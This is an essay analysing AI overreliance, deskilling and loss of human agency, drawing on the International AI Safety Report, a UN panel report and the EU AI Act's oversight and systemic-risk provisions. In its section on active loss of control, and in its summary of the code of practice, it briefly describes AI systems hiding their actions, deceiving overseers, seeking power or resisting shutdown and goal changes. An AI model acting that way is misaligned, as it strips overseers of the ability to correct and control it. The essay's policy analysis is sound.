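The experiment provides good evidence of overreliance but none of a lasting loss of ability. A participant who leaves an error alone because correcting it takes five clicks may well correct it when it takes one. If so, software designers can undo much of the harm by making corrections easier, which would be impossible if people had forgotten how to do the task.

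In another experiment in the section, participants wrote with the help of a chatbot, and both the opinions in their texts and their own opinions shifted toward those the chatbot suggested. The experiment involved no errors, so an accuracy test of the chatbot would not detect this threat to authenticity. Bengio and colleagues do not report how long the new opinions lasted.

For critical thinking, the main evidence is a study of 666 people in which heavier use of AI tools was associated with lower scores for critical-thinking behaviors. The study connected the two through cognitive offloading, since heavier users handed over more mental work and people who handed over more had lower scores. But participants assessed themselves, and a heavy user might truthfully report checking fewer sources without having lost the ability to check them. The cause could also run the other way, if people who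 dislike effortful thinking are quicker to take up AI. The study therefore cannot establish a lasting loss. Bengio and colleagues call this research nascent and ask for further studies.

They also discuss remedies, such as "reliance drills" that periodically test whether an organization's staff depend on AI too much. For example, a radiology department might add a few wrong markings to its scans and see who objects. Designers can also make users stop and think before they accept a suggestion, and there is some evidence that slower, more deliberate thinking counteracts mental shortcuts. But people often delegate work to AI because it is convenient, and compulsory practice would use up some of the time that the tool saves.

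### Companion apps

Bengio and colleagues identify AI companions as the main development since the first edition. These are chatbots that people use for emotionally engaging conversation, often in the role of a friend or partner. Some have tens of millions of users.

The largest dataset on emotional dependence comes from ChatGPT, which is not a companion app. OpenAI found possible signs of heightened emotional attachment in about 0.15% of weekly users and 0.03% of messages. Bengio and colleagues convert a similar figure, 0.07% of users with signs of psychosis or mania, into about 490,000 people. On the same basis, 0.15% would be roughly a million people.

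A million people is a lot, even if the percentage is tiny. But the signs are not diagnoses, and OpenAI applied its own criteria to its own data. A weekly figure also cannot show whether the same people are still attached a year later, or whether they were already isolated when they began.

A separate survey asked 404 regular users of companion apps why they keep using them. Enjoyment and curiosity were the most common reasons, ahead of passing time, reducing stress and seeking companionship. The answers make it harder to portray the typical user as desperately lonely. But they do not measure harm, and people can become dependent on something they started using for fun.

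Some studies link heavy use to more loneliness, more emotional dependence and less contact with other people, while others find that chatbots reduce loneliness. The direction of cause is again unclear, because people with existing vulnerabilities tend to use AI more heavily. Bengio and colleagues cite one study as an early example of long-term research, and it found no measurable effect on emotional dependence or social health. One such result does not settle the matter, but a study that follows people over time can detect lasting change better than a survey that compares heavy and light users once.

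Bengio and colleagues find no clear evidence that chatbots cause any particular mental health problem. They also report evidence of small to moderate improvements in depression among people who use specialist chatbots.

Children are the most obvious omission from this evidence. Oxford CCAI's *A reflection of 2026 International AI Safety Report and Children* (2026) criticizes the second edition for leaving significant gaps on how AI affects the autonomy of children, who are still developing. Bengio and colleagues mention that early use of AI may influence how children's skills and habits form, but the behavioral studies they describe in detail concern clinicians, chatbot users and experimental participants. A before-and-after test like the Polish one would be of limited use for children because it can detect the loss of an existing skill, whereas a child who relies on AI from the start may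 never acquire the skill.

### Active and passive loss of control

In the first edition, loss of control means that AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way of regaining it. Bengio's team distinguishes two ways this could happen. In active loss of control, an AI system undermines human control, for instance by hiding what it is doing or resisting shutdown. Someone may have instructed it to do so, or it may have acquired goals that its developers did not intend.

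Passive loss of control requires no such system. The International AI Safety Report gives several reasons why people might stop exercising oversight. An AI system's decisions may be too fast, complex or opaque to supervise, or people may trust the system so much that they see no need to supervise it. Competition can also push companies and governments to delegate more than they would like.

All of this could happen at an insurance company that uses ordinary claims software. The software settles thousands of claims a day for reasons the staff cannot follow. It is usually right, so the supervisors stop checking samples. Rival insurers that still check every claim are slower and more expensive, and they eventually stop too. The software always follows its instructions, but after some years nobody in the industry can tell whether its decisions are fair to customers.

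Whether loss of control is passive or active is a separate question from how quickly it happens. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), a paper on the safety of AI systems, lists speed as a separate dimension, ranging from instantaneous to a process lasting years. A government could pass a law that hands its tax assessments to an AI system overnight, and a hostile system could accumulate permissions slowly. The paper also records a view that losing control is a harm in itself, regardless of its consequences. On that view, the insurance industry has already suffered a harm even if every customer received the correct payment.

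The first edition describes passive loss of control in one paragraph and then focuses on the active kind, which Bengio's team says has received more attention from researchers. The second edition keeps the distinction only in a footnote, where Bengio and colleagues limit the section to active loss of control and attribute passive loss to over-reliance on AI for decisions or other important functions of society. They refer readers to the section on human autonomy for "similar scenarios", which they say they discuss only partly.

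| Form of the harm | Main place in January 2025 | Main place in February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A person accepts wrong output | Malfunctions: reliability | Systemic risks: human autonomy |
| A person loses a skill or fails to acquire one | Systemic risks: labor market | Systemic risks: human autonomy |
| People stop overseeing AI across society | Malfunctions: loss of control | Footnote under loss of control, with a reference to human autonomy |
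| An AI system undermines human control | Malfunctions: loss of control | Malfunctions: loss of control |

The move makes sense in principle, because a passive loss of control doesn't require a malfunction and so fits better under "systemic risks". In practice, the society-wide harm gets only a few sentences under its new heading, in the autonomy section's paragraph on gaps in the evidence. Bengio and colleagues write that some researchers argue weaker decision-making skills could leave people less able to oversee AI in critical sectors, and that this could erode the accountability of institutions. Individual losses might also accumulate across economic, political and social systems until they cross a threshold and cause wider damage.

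Speed, opacity and competition, which were the 2025 report's explanation for passive loss of control, play little part in the autonomy section. The section starts from effects on a person's mind, but the insurers in the example could lose control even if their employees' minds stayed sharp. The second edition's glossary defines "collective autonomy" as the capacity of a group to form and act on shared beliefs, values and goals. That would have been a good starting point for discussing the society-wide harm, but the section covers individual autonomy.

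The two forms of loss of control also affect each other. Bengio and colleagues explain that the danger from a hostile AI system depends partly on where people deploy it, what it can access and what they permit it to do. An electricity company that stops supervising its software has usually already given it broad permissions. Passive loss of control can therefore make the active kind more likely, and staff who have lost the habit of checking would be slower to notice it. Readers can easily miss this connection when the two forms are discussed in separate sections.

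### Extreme severity for one form, no grade for the other

Experts disagree about whether active loss of control could plausibly lead to outcomes as bad as human extinction. In the second edition, Bengio and colleagues therefore describe it as a risk of uncertain likelihood but potentially extreme severity.

The autonomy section has no comparable assessment. It contains findings about particular effects, such as the decline in adenoma detection, but no estimate of how likely or severe a general loss of autonomy would be. Bengio and colleagues call the possible effects on society "highly speculative" and say that researchers lack methods to detect or measure them.

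Passive loss of control therefore appears less serious in the 2026 edition than in the 2025 one. In 2025, Bengio's team treated both active and passive loss of control as possible routes to catastrophe, although they wrote that researchers had described those routes only in broad terms. The 2026 section covers only active scenarios, so its statement about extreme severity applies only to them. Bengio and colleagues give no evidence that passive loss would be milder, and the change comes from where they discuss it.

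The gaps they list would make a grade difficult to assign. Researchers have no agreed definition of autonomy in human-AI interaction, so two studies may measure different things under the same name. Companies hold most of the data on how people use chatbots, and outsiders have limited access to it. Sustained use is also too recent for much long-term research, so policymakers cannot tell whether a change in behavior is a temporary adjustment to a new tool or a lasting decline.

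### The UN panel's preliminary report

The UN General Assembly established the 40-member Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in 2025. The United Nations (2026) released the panel's preliminary findings on July 1, 2026, and its first comprehensive report is due in 2027. Bengio co-chairs the panel with the journalist Maria Ressa, and two other members, Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir, were senior advisers for the second edition of the International AI Safety Report. Agreement between the panel and the report is therefore weaker confirmation than agreement between entirely separate groups would be.

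The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) presents findings in seven domains. Section 3.6 covers cultural and individual flourishing, autonomy and child safety. This grouping is broader than the one in Bengio and colleagues' edition, since it includes dependence on chatbots, AI-generated images of child sexual abuse and the exclusion of most of the world's languages. The heading mentions children, but the discussion of them is mostly about abuse and about AI toys that may displace human contact. The panel does not discuss the loss of professional skills here, and it mentions overreliance in connection with chatbots that companies have designed for engagement.

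On companionship, the panel reports that chatbots can reduce loneliness in the short term about as well as human interaction can, but that they also create risks of dependency, manipulation, and harm in a crisis. At least 24% of adults in the United States use chatbots for therapy and companionship. This is far more than OpenAI's 0.15% because it measures use, whereas OpenAI looked for signs of unhealthy attachment.

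The panel describes harm in stronger terms than Bengio and colleagues do. It refers to documented cases of serious harm, including death, and cites studies that found harmful responses in 9% of interactions. But it says that court cases "allege" that particular deaths resulted from chatbots' failures to respond properly to suicidal thoughts. A lawsuit can document that a death followed a conversation with a chatbot without establishing that the conversation caused it. The panel's wording is compatible with Bengio and colleagues' statement that causation remains unclear, but a reader of the summary alone could easily think otherwise.

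The material on languages also bears on overreliance, although the panel does not present it that way. Machine translation has turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides" in Tigrinya, a language spoken by seven to nine million people in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia. How much trust is too much depends on how reliable a system is, which varies with the language. A nurse may be sensible to trust a translation between English and Spanish, but the same degree of trust in a Tigrinya translation puts patients in danger. General advice to trust AI a little less would not suit either case well.

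The panel warns that most UN member states depend on AI systems that they cannot build, inspect, audit or fully adapt. This is similar to the last stage of the radiology case, in which a health minister cannot check whether the software still works. But a country can reach that position without losing any skill, because the companies and expertise are elsewhere.

Section 3.7, on governance, comes closer to describing passive loss of control. The panel finds that nobody has turned human oversight into a measurable requirement. A hospital can record that a radiologist signed every scan, but the signature doesn't prove she looked carefully. If oversight decayed across a whole health service, the official records might show no change. The panel also recommends judging a country's capacity for AI partly by how AI affects people's skills and their reliance on it, since standard measures count investments,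 training programs and institutions.

According to UN News (2026), Secretary-General António Guterres said at the launch that "the science is here" and urged governments not to wait. The panel is much less certain about autonomy. It says it cannot yet draw confident conclusions about some subjects, including the effects of AI on individuals and groups, and that the path from individual use to consequences for society is poorly understood. It describes the existing evidence as snapshots, such as engagement figures, documented harms and case studies, a description that also fits three months of colonoscopy records.

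## The EU AI Act's provision on automation bias

The European Union has made human oversight a legal requirement, although the UN panel found that nobody had made it a measurable one. Under the EU AI Act, companies that supply certain AI systems must design them so that people can supervise them effectively. Article 14(4)(b) adds that the supervisors must be able to stay aware of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) believe, in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, that this is the first rule in EU law to name a cognitive bias. Automation bias is the only one the Act names. The clause protects people affected by a decision, such as patients and job applicants, but does not treat the supervisor's own loss of skill as a harm.

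### Which systems are high-risk

The Act has several tiers of risk. It bans the practices in the top tier, such as scoring people on their social behavior in ways that lead to unjustified treatment. The next tier is high-risk systems, which companies may sell only if the systems meet a long list of requirements. Laux and Ruschemeier cite a European Commission estimate that 5% to 15% of AI systems on the EU market are high-risk. Some other systems that interact with people are subject only to transparency rules, and most of the rest have few obligations. The most capable general-purpose models have their own rules.

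Article 6, whose current wording appears in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), sets out two ways an AI system can be classed as high-risk. The first covers AI systems that are products, or safety components of products, under the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, if the product needs an independent assessment before sale. Annex I includes the law on medical devices, so the scan-reading software in the radiology case would probably qualify. The second covers sensitive uses listed in Annex III, including education, credit scoring, asylum and criminal proceedings.

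A provider, the company that develops a system and puts it on the market, can exempt a system on the second list by concluding that it poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. The provider makes this assessment itself but must document its reasons and register the system. Systems that profile people cannot be exempted.

Laux and Ruschemeier object that the exemption overlooks automation bias. One of its conditions covers systems that look for departures from earlier decisions and are not meant to replace or influence a finished human assessment without proper review. But people may not use a system as its provider intends. Suppose a school's software compares a teacher's grades with her earlier ones and flags unusual results. The provider intends the flags as a reason to look again, but a tired teacher may change every flagged grade. If the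 software is exempt, Article 14 does not apply, and nobody has to warn her about automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest requiring providers to consider the bias before they claim the exemption.

A system's risk tier under the Act depends on what people use it for. A design that encourages overreliance does not make a system high-risk, so the tier does not measure how severe overreliance is. Software that marks university entrance exams can be high-risk even if every examiner distrusts it. A companion chatbot is not high-risk merely because its users have become dependent on it.

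The Commission can add uses to Annex III, based on criteria that come closer to a severity scale. They include how intense the harm could be, how many people it could affect and whether it would be easy to reverse. Another criterion is how far people are "dependent on the outcome" of a system because they cannot opt out. This describes someone who has to accept an automated decision on a benefit claim, but not the official who has stopped checking those decisions.

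### What an overseer must be able to do

Article 14 first requires providers to design and build high-risk systems, including their interfaces, so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. This oversight is meant to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, especially those that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements. The overseer is therefore one of the last safeguards against errors that testing and good data have failed to prevent.

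The provider can build oversight measures into the system or specify measures for the deployer, the organization that uses the system. The measures must be in proportion to the risk, the system's autonomy and the context. The provider must also supply the system in a way that gives overseers five abilities, "as appropriate and proportionate".

| Point | What the overseer must be able to do | How it might apply to the radiologist |
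|---|---|---|
| 4(a) | Understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for faults | She knows that the software tends to miss faint shadows |
| 4(b) | Remain aware of the tendency to rely on its output too much | She knows that a long run of correct readings can make her less careful |
| 4(c) | Interpret the output correctly | She knows whether "clear" means no tumor or only a low probability of one |
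| 4(d) | Decide not to use the system, or override its output | She can order more tests on a scan that the software has cleared |
| 4(e) | Intervene in the system or stop it safely | She can switch it off if its markings stop making sense |

Point 4(b) applies particularly to systems that give information or recommendations for a person to act on. Automation bias can do the most to undermine the other four abilities in these systems. For example, a radiologist who never doubts the software will not use its override button.

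A further paragraph covers remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. National or EU law can waive this rule as disproportionate in policing, migration, border control and asylum. A second person is a stronger safeguard than a warning, but the safeguard is weaker if both people have already seen the match and are inclined to believe it.

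### Provider, deployer and overseer

In the radiology case, the software company is the provider, the hospital is the deployer and the radiologist is the overseer. Three articles divide the duties:

| Article | Who has the duty | What they must do | Systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Providers and deployers | Take measures to support the AI literacy of their staff | All AI systems |
| 14 | Providers | Make effective oversight possible, including awareness of automation bias | High-risk systems |
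| 26(2) | Deployers | Assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support | High-risk systems |

Article 26(2) covers one form of lost agency, although it does not mention automation bias. A hospital that forbade its skilled diagnosticians to overrule the software would have trouble showing that they had the authority the article requires.

The Act's definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional use, so someone who asks a chatbot for advice at home has no duties as a deployer. No employer has to train them or give them time to check the answers either.

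The duty on AI literacy is broader, but the EU weakened it in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. Providers and deployers previously had to do their best to ensure a sufficient level of literacy among their staff. They now have to take measures that support its development, but need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. According to the preamble, the stricter duty did not suit every organization and burdened smaller businesses in particular. A hospital could perhaps now comply by offering a sensible course on automation bias, even if some of its doctors learned little from it.

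AI literacy would not prevent deskilling, because the Act defines it as the skills and knowledge people need to deploy AI in an informed way and recognize its opportunities and risks. A radiologist could meet this definition and still forget how to read a scan.

### Fines and dates

A provider that fails to enable awareness of automation bias can be fined under Article 99(4), according to Laux and Ruschemeier. Tech Jack Solutions, a compliance website, gives the maximum fine under Article 99 as 3% of global annual turnover, which would be €60 million for a company with a turnover of €2 billion.

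Nobody can yet receive such a fine, because the Digital Omnibus postponed the duties in Articles 14 and 26. For the uses listed in Annex III, the duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026, and will now apply from December 2, 2027. For products under Annex I, such as medical devices, the new date is August 2, 2028. The European Union says the delay is mainly because the technical standards that companies need were late, as were the national authorities that are supposed to supervise those companies.

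Some systems will be exempt for longer. If a company lawfully sells one unit of a high-risk system before the relevant date, it can keep selling the same model afterward without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. A scan reader first sold in July 2028 could therefore stay on the market for years without the oversight features in Article 14, though frequent updates would make this less likely.

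The Omnibus also allows the Commission to limit some requirements, including Article 14, for products under Annex I where existing safety law gives equal or better protection. The rules on automation bias in medical software could therefore end up partly in medical device law. The Commission has until August 2, 2027 to decide which requirements it will limit. This power does not cover Article 26, so hospitals would still need competent overseers.

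### Whose harm counts

The purpose of Article 14 is narrower than some of the ideas that led to it. *Legal Requirements for Human Oversight Within the AI-Act-Proposal* (Griesel and Matschak, 2025) traces the article to guidelines by an expert group that advised the Commission. The group wanted AI systems to leave users' self-determination intact and help them make better decisions in line with their own goals. On that view, a system that weakened its user's judgment would fall short even if nobody else suffered. *Better together?* (Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi, 2025) notes that the final Act refers to health, safety and fundamental rights but does not expressly give human autonomy as a purpose of oversight.

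Laux and Ruschemeier quote a European Parliament opinion from the legislative process, which warned that people may trust AI more than their own judgment and can then miss opportunities to gain experience and refine their skills. These could be the skills of a profession or of working with AI, but either way the passage describes a loss to the user. The preamble to the final Act has no equivalent passage on automation bias.

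The Act's definition of a "serious incident" has a similar gap. It covers death, serious damage to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. A patient's death could be a serious incident if the radiologist missed the tumor because she trusted the software. Her department's gradual loss of skill would not count until it harmed a patient or disrupted a service, as on the severity scale in the survey by Saeri and colleagues.

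Laux and Ruschemeier offer a reading that gives more weight to agency. People can also make mistakes by distrusting a good system, but the Act names only the tendency to trust it too much. In their reading, legislators may therefore have been willing to tolerate human error as long as it did not shift power over decisions to machines. This may plausibly explain why the Act names automation bias, but it does not create a duty to preserve anyone's skill.

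Article 26(2) might create such a duty indirectly. A hospital has to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, and someone who can no longer recognize a tumor without software would struggle to catch the software's mistakes. The hospital might therefore have to give its radiologists regular practice at reading scans unaided. But the article does not specify how good they must be or how often they should be tested. Each hospital also has to find overseers for its own systems only, so a country could slowly run out of people to train the next generation even if every hospital complied.

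The rules on risk management are unlikely to cover that decline. Under Article 9, a provider must address only risks it can reasonably reduce through the system's design or technical information. A company that makes software that reads medical scans can improve its interface, but it has little influence over how a country trains doctors. The Act leaves member states free to protect workers more strongly when employers use AI, so national laws or collective agreements could require hospitals to maintain their staff's skills.

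The Act treats manipulation more strictly than automation bias. Article 5 bans systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to impair people's ability to make an informed decision, if this is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. It also bans systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. Ordinary overreliance falls under neither ban, because a person can trust an honest and useful system too much without being manipulated or exploited. Google's safety framework similarly has a threshold for manipulation but none for dependence.

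### Awareness does not guarantee correction

Laux and Ruschemeier mainly criticize the provision for requiring providers to enable awareness of automation bias, when the aim should be to reduce it. A provider might conclude that a notice in the manual or a message on the screen is enough. An overseer could read the message and still approve whatever the system recommends. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that such a warning is not enough under the law, because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective. A court could accept that argument, but the wording of point 4(b) gives providers some room to dispute it.

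Raising awareness is also only one way to reduce automation bias. Research links the bias to tiredness, personality, training, workload, task difficulty, interface design and whether people have to account for their decisions. A hospital might prevent more errors by halving the number of scans each radiologist has to read than by giving a lecture on psychology, even though the lighter workload would not make anyone more aware of the bias.

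Most of these causes are outside the provider's control. The software company can change the interface and the instructions, but the hospital decides how many scans a radiologist reads in a shift. Laux and Ruschemeier trace the mismatch to European product safety law, which places most duties on the maker of a product. That approach works better for faults in a machine than for faults that arise from how a busy organization uses it. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that Article 26(2) should be read together with Article 14, so that deployers would also have to address automation bias as far as they can. They call this interpretation plausible, but it is not settled law.

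Warnings can also make overseers too distrustful of a system. A provider that fears a fine might design its system to express doubt about every result, and overseers might then reject good recommendations. Those errors would harm the deployer and the people who were misdiagnosed or whose applications were wrongly decided. Psychologists call the tendency to distrust algorithms, even when they are more accurate than people, algorithm aversion. Laux and Ruschemeier criticize the Act for singling out automation bias when research has not established how the two tendencies interact.

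Enforcement would be difficult even if everyone agreed on the duty. Awareness is a state of mind, and a court can rarely tell from a single mistaken decision whether bias caused it, because the overseer may have considered the evidence carefully and still been wrong. Researchers usually demonstrate automation bias in experiments with many decisions, and repeating a hospital's work as an experiment for a court case would be slow and expensive. Laux and Ruschemeier therefore expect courts to rely on psychologists who review the conditions of oversight. For example, time stamps showing that an official approved hundreds of recommendations at four seconds each would be good evidence that nobody had read them.

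Sometimes there is no agreed correct answer either. Laux and Ruschemeier give the example of hiring software whose provider treats a result as fair if every group's selection rate is at least 80% of the highest group's rate. The system selects three of ten women and four of ten men for interview. The women's rate of 30% is 75% of the men's rate of 40%, so the result fails the provider's test. An overseer may still accept the result after reviewing the individual applications, and EU discrimination law does not bind them to the provider's formula. An outsider could not tell from the result whether the overseer had deferred to the machine or exercised judgment.

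The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing. In a case about the credit-scoring company SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice considered how decisively a lender's final decision depended on an automated score. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that a decision can count as automated even if a person who knows about automation bias formally makes it. On this reading, the overseer's actual influence matters rather than their awareness of the bias, but the right again belongs to the person affected by the decision.

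### Whether overseers correct AI in practice

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, tested human oversight in an experiment with 1,400 professionals. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) describes the study. It was published by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data. The participants made hiring and lending decisions, and some received recommendations from an AI system while others did not. The researchers used two systems, one designed to reduce bias and one not, and also held interviews and workshops.

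The researchers did not find that the overseers followed the fair system more often than the unfair one, which they should have done if they had been correcting discrimination. The participants also tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness, whether the company had stated those interests or only implied them.

This is a serious problem for Article 14, because protecting fundamental rights is one of the purposes of oversight. But the participants may have rejected fair and unfair advice equally often, so the result does not show that they accepted everything the systems recommended. It also does not show that automation bias was the cause. A manager may recognize that a recommendation is unfair and follow it anyway because it seems good for the company. Training about automation bias would do little to change that decision.

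The EDPS reports another experiment, a 2021 study in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressant treatments for patients described in short case histories. Some saw recommendations from a machine-learning system, with different kinds of explanation. When a recommendation was wrong but came with a limited, easily understood explanation, the clinicians' choices became significantly less accurate. A provider that adds simple explanations to help overseers interpret the output, as Article 14(4)(c) requires, could therefore worsen the overreliance described in Article 14(4)(b).

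Explanations are not always harmful. The EDPS also cites research by Vasconcelos and colleagues in which explanations were more useful when the task was hard, the explanation was simple and people had an incentive to get the answer right. Those conditions may not hold for an official who has a backlog of cases and gains nothing by finding an error.

Figures from everyday use are harder to interpret. An audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. If such a system were right in 95 out of 100 cases, officers who rejected only its five errors would agree with it 95% of the time. So would officers who accepted all five errors and rejected five correct assessments, which would make the results worse than if the system had decided alone. Auditors can interpret an agreement rate only if they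 also know when the system was wrong.

### Guidance and technical standards

The EDPS's recommendations address much of what Laux and Ruschemeier find missing from Article 14. They are aimed at the organizations that use AI as well as those that make it. The EDPS recommends that employers give overseers enough time, train them with examples of the system's failures and make sure they can disagree with the system without fear of punishment. It also recommends regular external audits of people's behavior as well as the system's performance. The paper is explicitly not a legal interpretation, so a deployer that ignored the recommendations would not necessarily break the law.

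The EDPS suggests that auditors consider whether overseers should record their own judgment before they see the system's output. This makes automation bias easier to detect, because the records show whether overseers changed their judgment after seeing the output. Radiologists, for example, would also have to keep reading scans unaided, so a measure meant to protect patients could slow the radiologists' loss of skill. The drawback is the time it would take, as with the reliance drills that Bengio and colleagues discuss.

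Spain's AI supervisory agency has proposed a more direct test of reliance. In non-binding guidance on Article 14, AESIA (2025) recommends that providers include a "forced error" mode, in which the system deliberately produces some wrong outputs. The deployer would use it before the system goes live and later in training. In AESIA's example, the software that controls an insulin pump suggests an unsuitable dose based on abnormal blood values, and the doctor has to notice the mistake, flag it and enter the right dose.

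The forced error mode addresses two of the criticisms. It goes beyond telling people about a bias by testing whether they correct errors, and it gives both the provider and the deployer something to do. It would also produce repeated observations, which a court lacks when it has only one bad decision to examine. But AESIA would allow the mode only in test environments, because a deliberate error in normal use could cause real harm. Doctors who know they are being tested may be more careful than they would be at the end of a long shift.

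The EDPS describes airport security software that tests screeners during their normal work by inserting images of fictional threats into X-ray scans of luggage at unpredictable times. The software immediately shows screeners whether they caught the threat, which prevents a false alarm from going any further. A hospital could try something similar with scans of invented patients, as long as those scans could never enter a real patient's records.

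AESIA's advice on how much to automate may be less helpful. For high-risk systems, it generally recommends that a person validate every action, even when there are many. This gives each affected person a human check, but the heavy, repetitive workload encourages automation bias. The EDPS discusses reviewing a sample of decisions as an alternative. Overseers would have more time for each case, but they would find errors only after the decisions had taken effect, and people outside the sample would have no human check.

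AESIA also interprets point 4(b) as a reminder that final responsibility lies with the people who interact with the system. The EDPS is more cautious about blaming overseers. It describes how advisers in Poland's employment service were formally allowed to change an algorithm's classification of job seekers, but had too much work and too little training to do so well. Some managers also discouraged or prohibited changes.

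Harmonized standards, which translate the Act's general requirements into technical specifications, could settle some of these questions. A company that follows them is presumed to comply with the law. The relevant draft, prEN 18229-1, covers logging, transparency and human oversight. In December 2025, AESIA described it as still under development. Its final wording may largely determine whether a provider can satisfy point 4(b) with a warning or has to test how people respond.

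Laux and Ruschemeier want such standards to refer to the current state of research on how people interact with AI. Providers, and ideally deployers, would then have to update their methods as the evidence changed, and they could address algorithm aversion as well as automation bias. Testing every oversight arrangement for bias would be the most rigorous approach, but they doubt that legislators or standards bodies would impose the cost. As a cheaper option, they suggest a checklist of causes and remedies, verified by psychologists. A checklist could include periodic tests of overseers without the system, to check whether they still have the skill to judge its output.

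## Systemic risk in the EU AI Act and its code of practice

Article 14 applies to individual high-risk systems, so it can do little about a skill that disappears across a whole country. Regulators could instead address such a harm through the EU AI Act's requirement that providers of the most capable general-purpose AI models assess and reduce "systemic risks", which can include harm to society as a whole. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out a voluntary way to meet this requirement. The Code lists four risks that every signatory must assess, and neither deskilling nor loss of human agency is one of them. The first two drafts mentioned human agency as something to consider, but the third draft and the final version did not.

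### The legal definition

Article 3(65) defines a systemic risk as one specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale across the value chain, from the company that trains a model to the businesses that build products on it.

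The Act's meaning of "systemic risk" is much narrower than that of the International AI Safety Report, which uses the term for harm from AI's wide use in society. The scan reader in the radiology case is specialized software, so the Act's rules on systemic risk would not cover it. They could become relevant if hospitals replaced it with a general-purpose model or a product that runs on one.

The EU AI Act's *Article 51* classifies models with high-impact capabilities as models with systemic risk. It presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations. In a statement published with the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* (2025), the chairs of the code of practice wrote that they had assumed the duties for these models would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies. They warned that hundreds of models could pass the threshold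 within a few years, and urged the Commission to limit the duties to risks specific to the frontier of AI capabilities.

Recital 110, in the preamble to the EU AI Act, gives examples of systemic risks. They include major accidents, disruption of critical sectors, serious harm to public health, damage to democratic processes and the spread of illegal or false content. It also lists easier weapons development, cyberattacks, control of physical systems, models that copy themselves, discrimination and threats to privacy. The last example is an event that sets off a chain reaction across an entire city, community or "domain activity". Medicine could be such a domain, but deskilling is a gradual loss of skill that does not start with a particular event. The list is not exhaustive, so deskilling is not ruled out.

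Article 55 requires providers of these models to evaluate them, assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level, report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattacks. These duties apply whether or not a provider signs the Code.

### Four named risks and an open list

Signing the Code helps a provider show that it complies with the Act, but it is not conclusive proof. Before a signatory puts a model on the market, it must identify the model's systemic risks, analyze them and decide whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it must add safeguards and assess the risks again. According to CSET, the provider must repeat this process until all the identified risks are acceptable.

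Every signatory must assess these four risks:

| Risk | What it covers | Connection to dependence on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Enabling attacks or accidents | None |
| Loss of control | People losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model | Possible, if people depend on a model too much to shut it down |
| Cyber offence | Enabling large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks | None |
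| Harmful manipulation | Enabling the strategic distortion of beliefs or behavior, aimed at large populations or high-stakes decision-makers | Loss of agency through manipulation, but not through ordinary reliance |

Loss of control is the systemic risk closest to overreliance and loss of human agency. Its definition could cover a health service that relies on a model so heavily that nobody dares to switch it off. But Samwald and colleagues mostly list causes that concern the model, such as deception, power-seeking and resistance to having its goals changed. They do not mention misplaced trust or lost skill. A signatory could therefore concentrate on models that work against their overseers and give little thought to passive loss of control.

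Signatories must also look for other systemic risks. They first list possible risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole, using research, incident reports, information from the Commission's AI Office and a set of examples in the Code. They then examine the nature and sources of each risk and decide which ones are systemic.

Human agency is not among the examples, but some forms of dependence would fit under the ones listed. Emotional dependence on chatbots could be a risk to public mental health, and a decline in doctors' skills could be a risk to a critical sector. The possible sources of risk include using a model for applications that do not match its capabilities, which is close to overreliance in its usual sense. A lack of long-term studies would not be a sufficient reason to ignore deskilling, because under the Code's precautionary principle,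 signatories should take current adoption rates into account when scientific data do not allow a complete assessment.

### Would society-wide deskilling qualify?

The Code lists three essential characteristics of a systemic risk, taken from the legal definition, and six contributing ones. Samwald and colleagues do not apply them to deskilling, so the assessments below are an interpretation that a provider or the AI Office could dispute. The assessments are for a hypothetical scenario in which, over twenty years, most doctors, lawyers and programmers in the EU become unable to work without a few general-purpose models.

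| Characteristic | Type | Verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific to high-impact capabilities | Essential | Fails for narrow skills, arguable for broad ones | Simpler tools also cause deskilling |
| Significant impact on the EU market | Essential | Meets, if the loss is reasonably foreseeable | Whole professions would be affected |
| Can spread at scale across the value chain | Essential | Meets | Many companies build products on the same model |
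| Increases with capabilities | Contributing | Meets | People can hand over more work to a better model |
| Increases with reach | Contributing | Meets | Fewer people keep practicing |
| Can materialize rapidly | Contributing | Fails | The loss takes years or decades |
| Compounds or cascades | Contributing | Arguable | Lost skills could make other risks worse |
| Difficult or impossible to reverse | Contributing | Meets at the scale of a country | Nobody may be left to teach |
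| A few actors or events can trigger it | Contributing | Arguable | There are few suppliers but millions of users |

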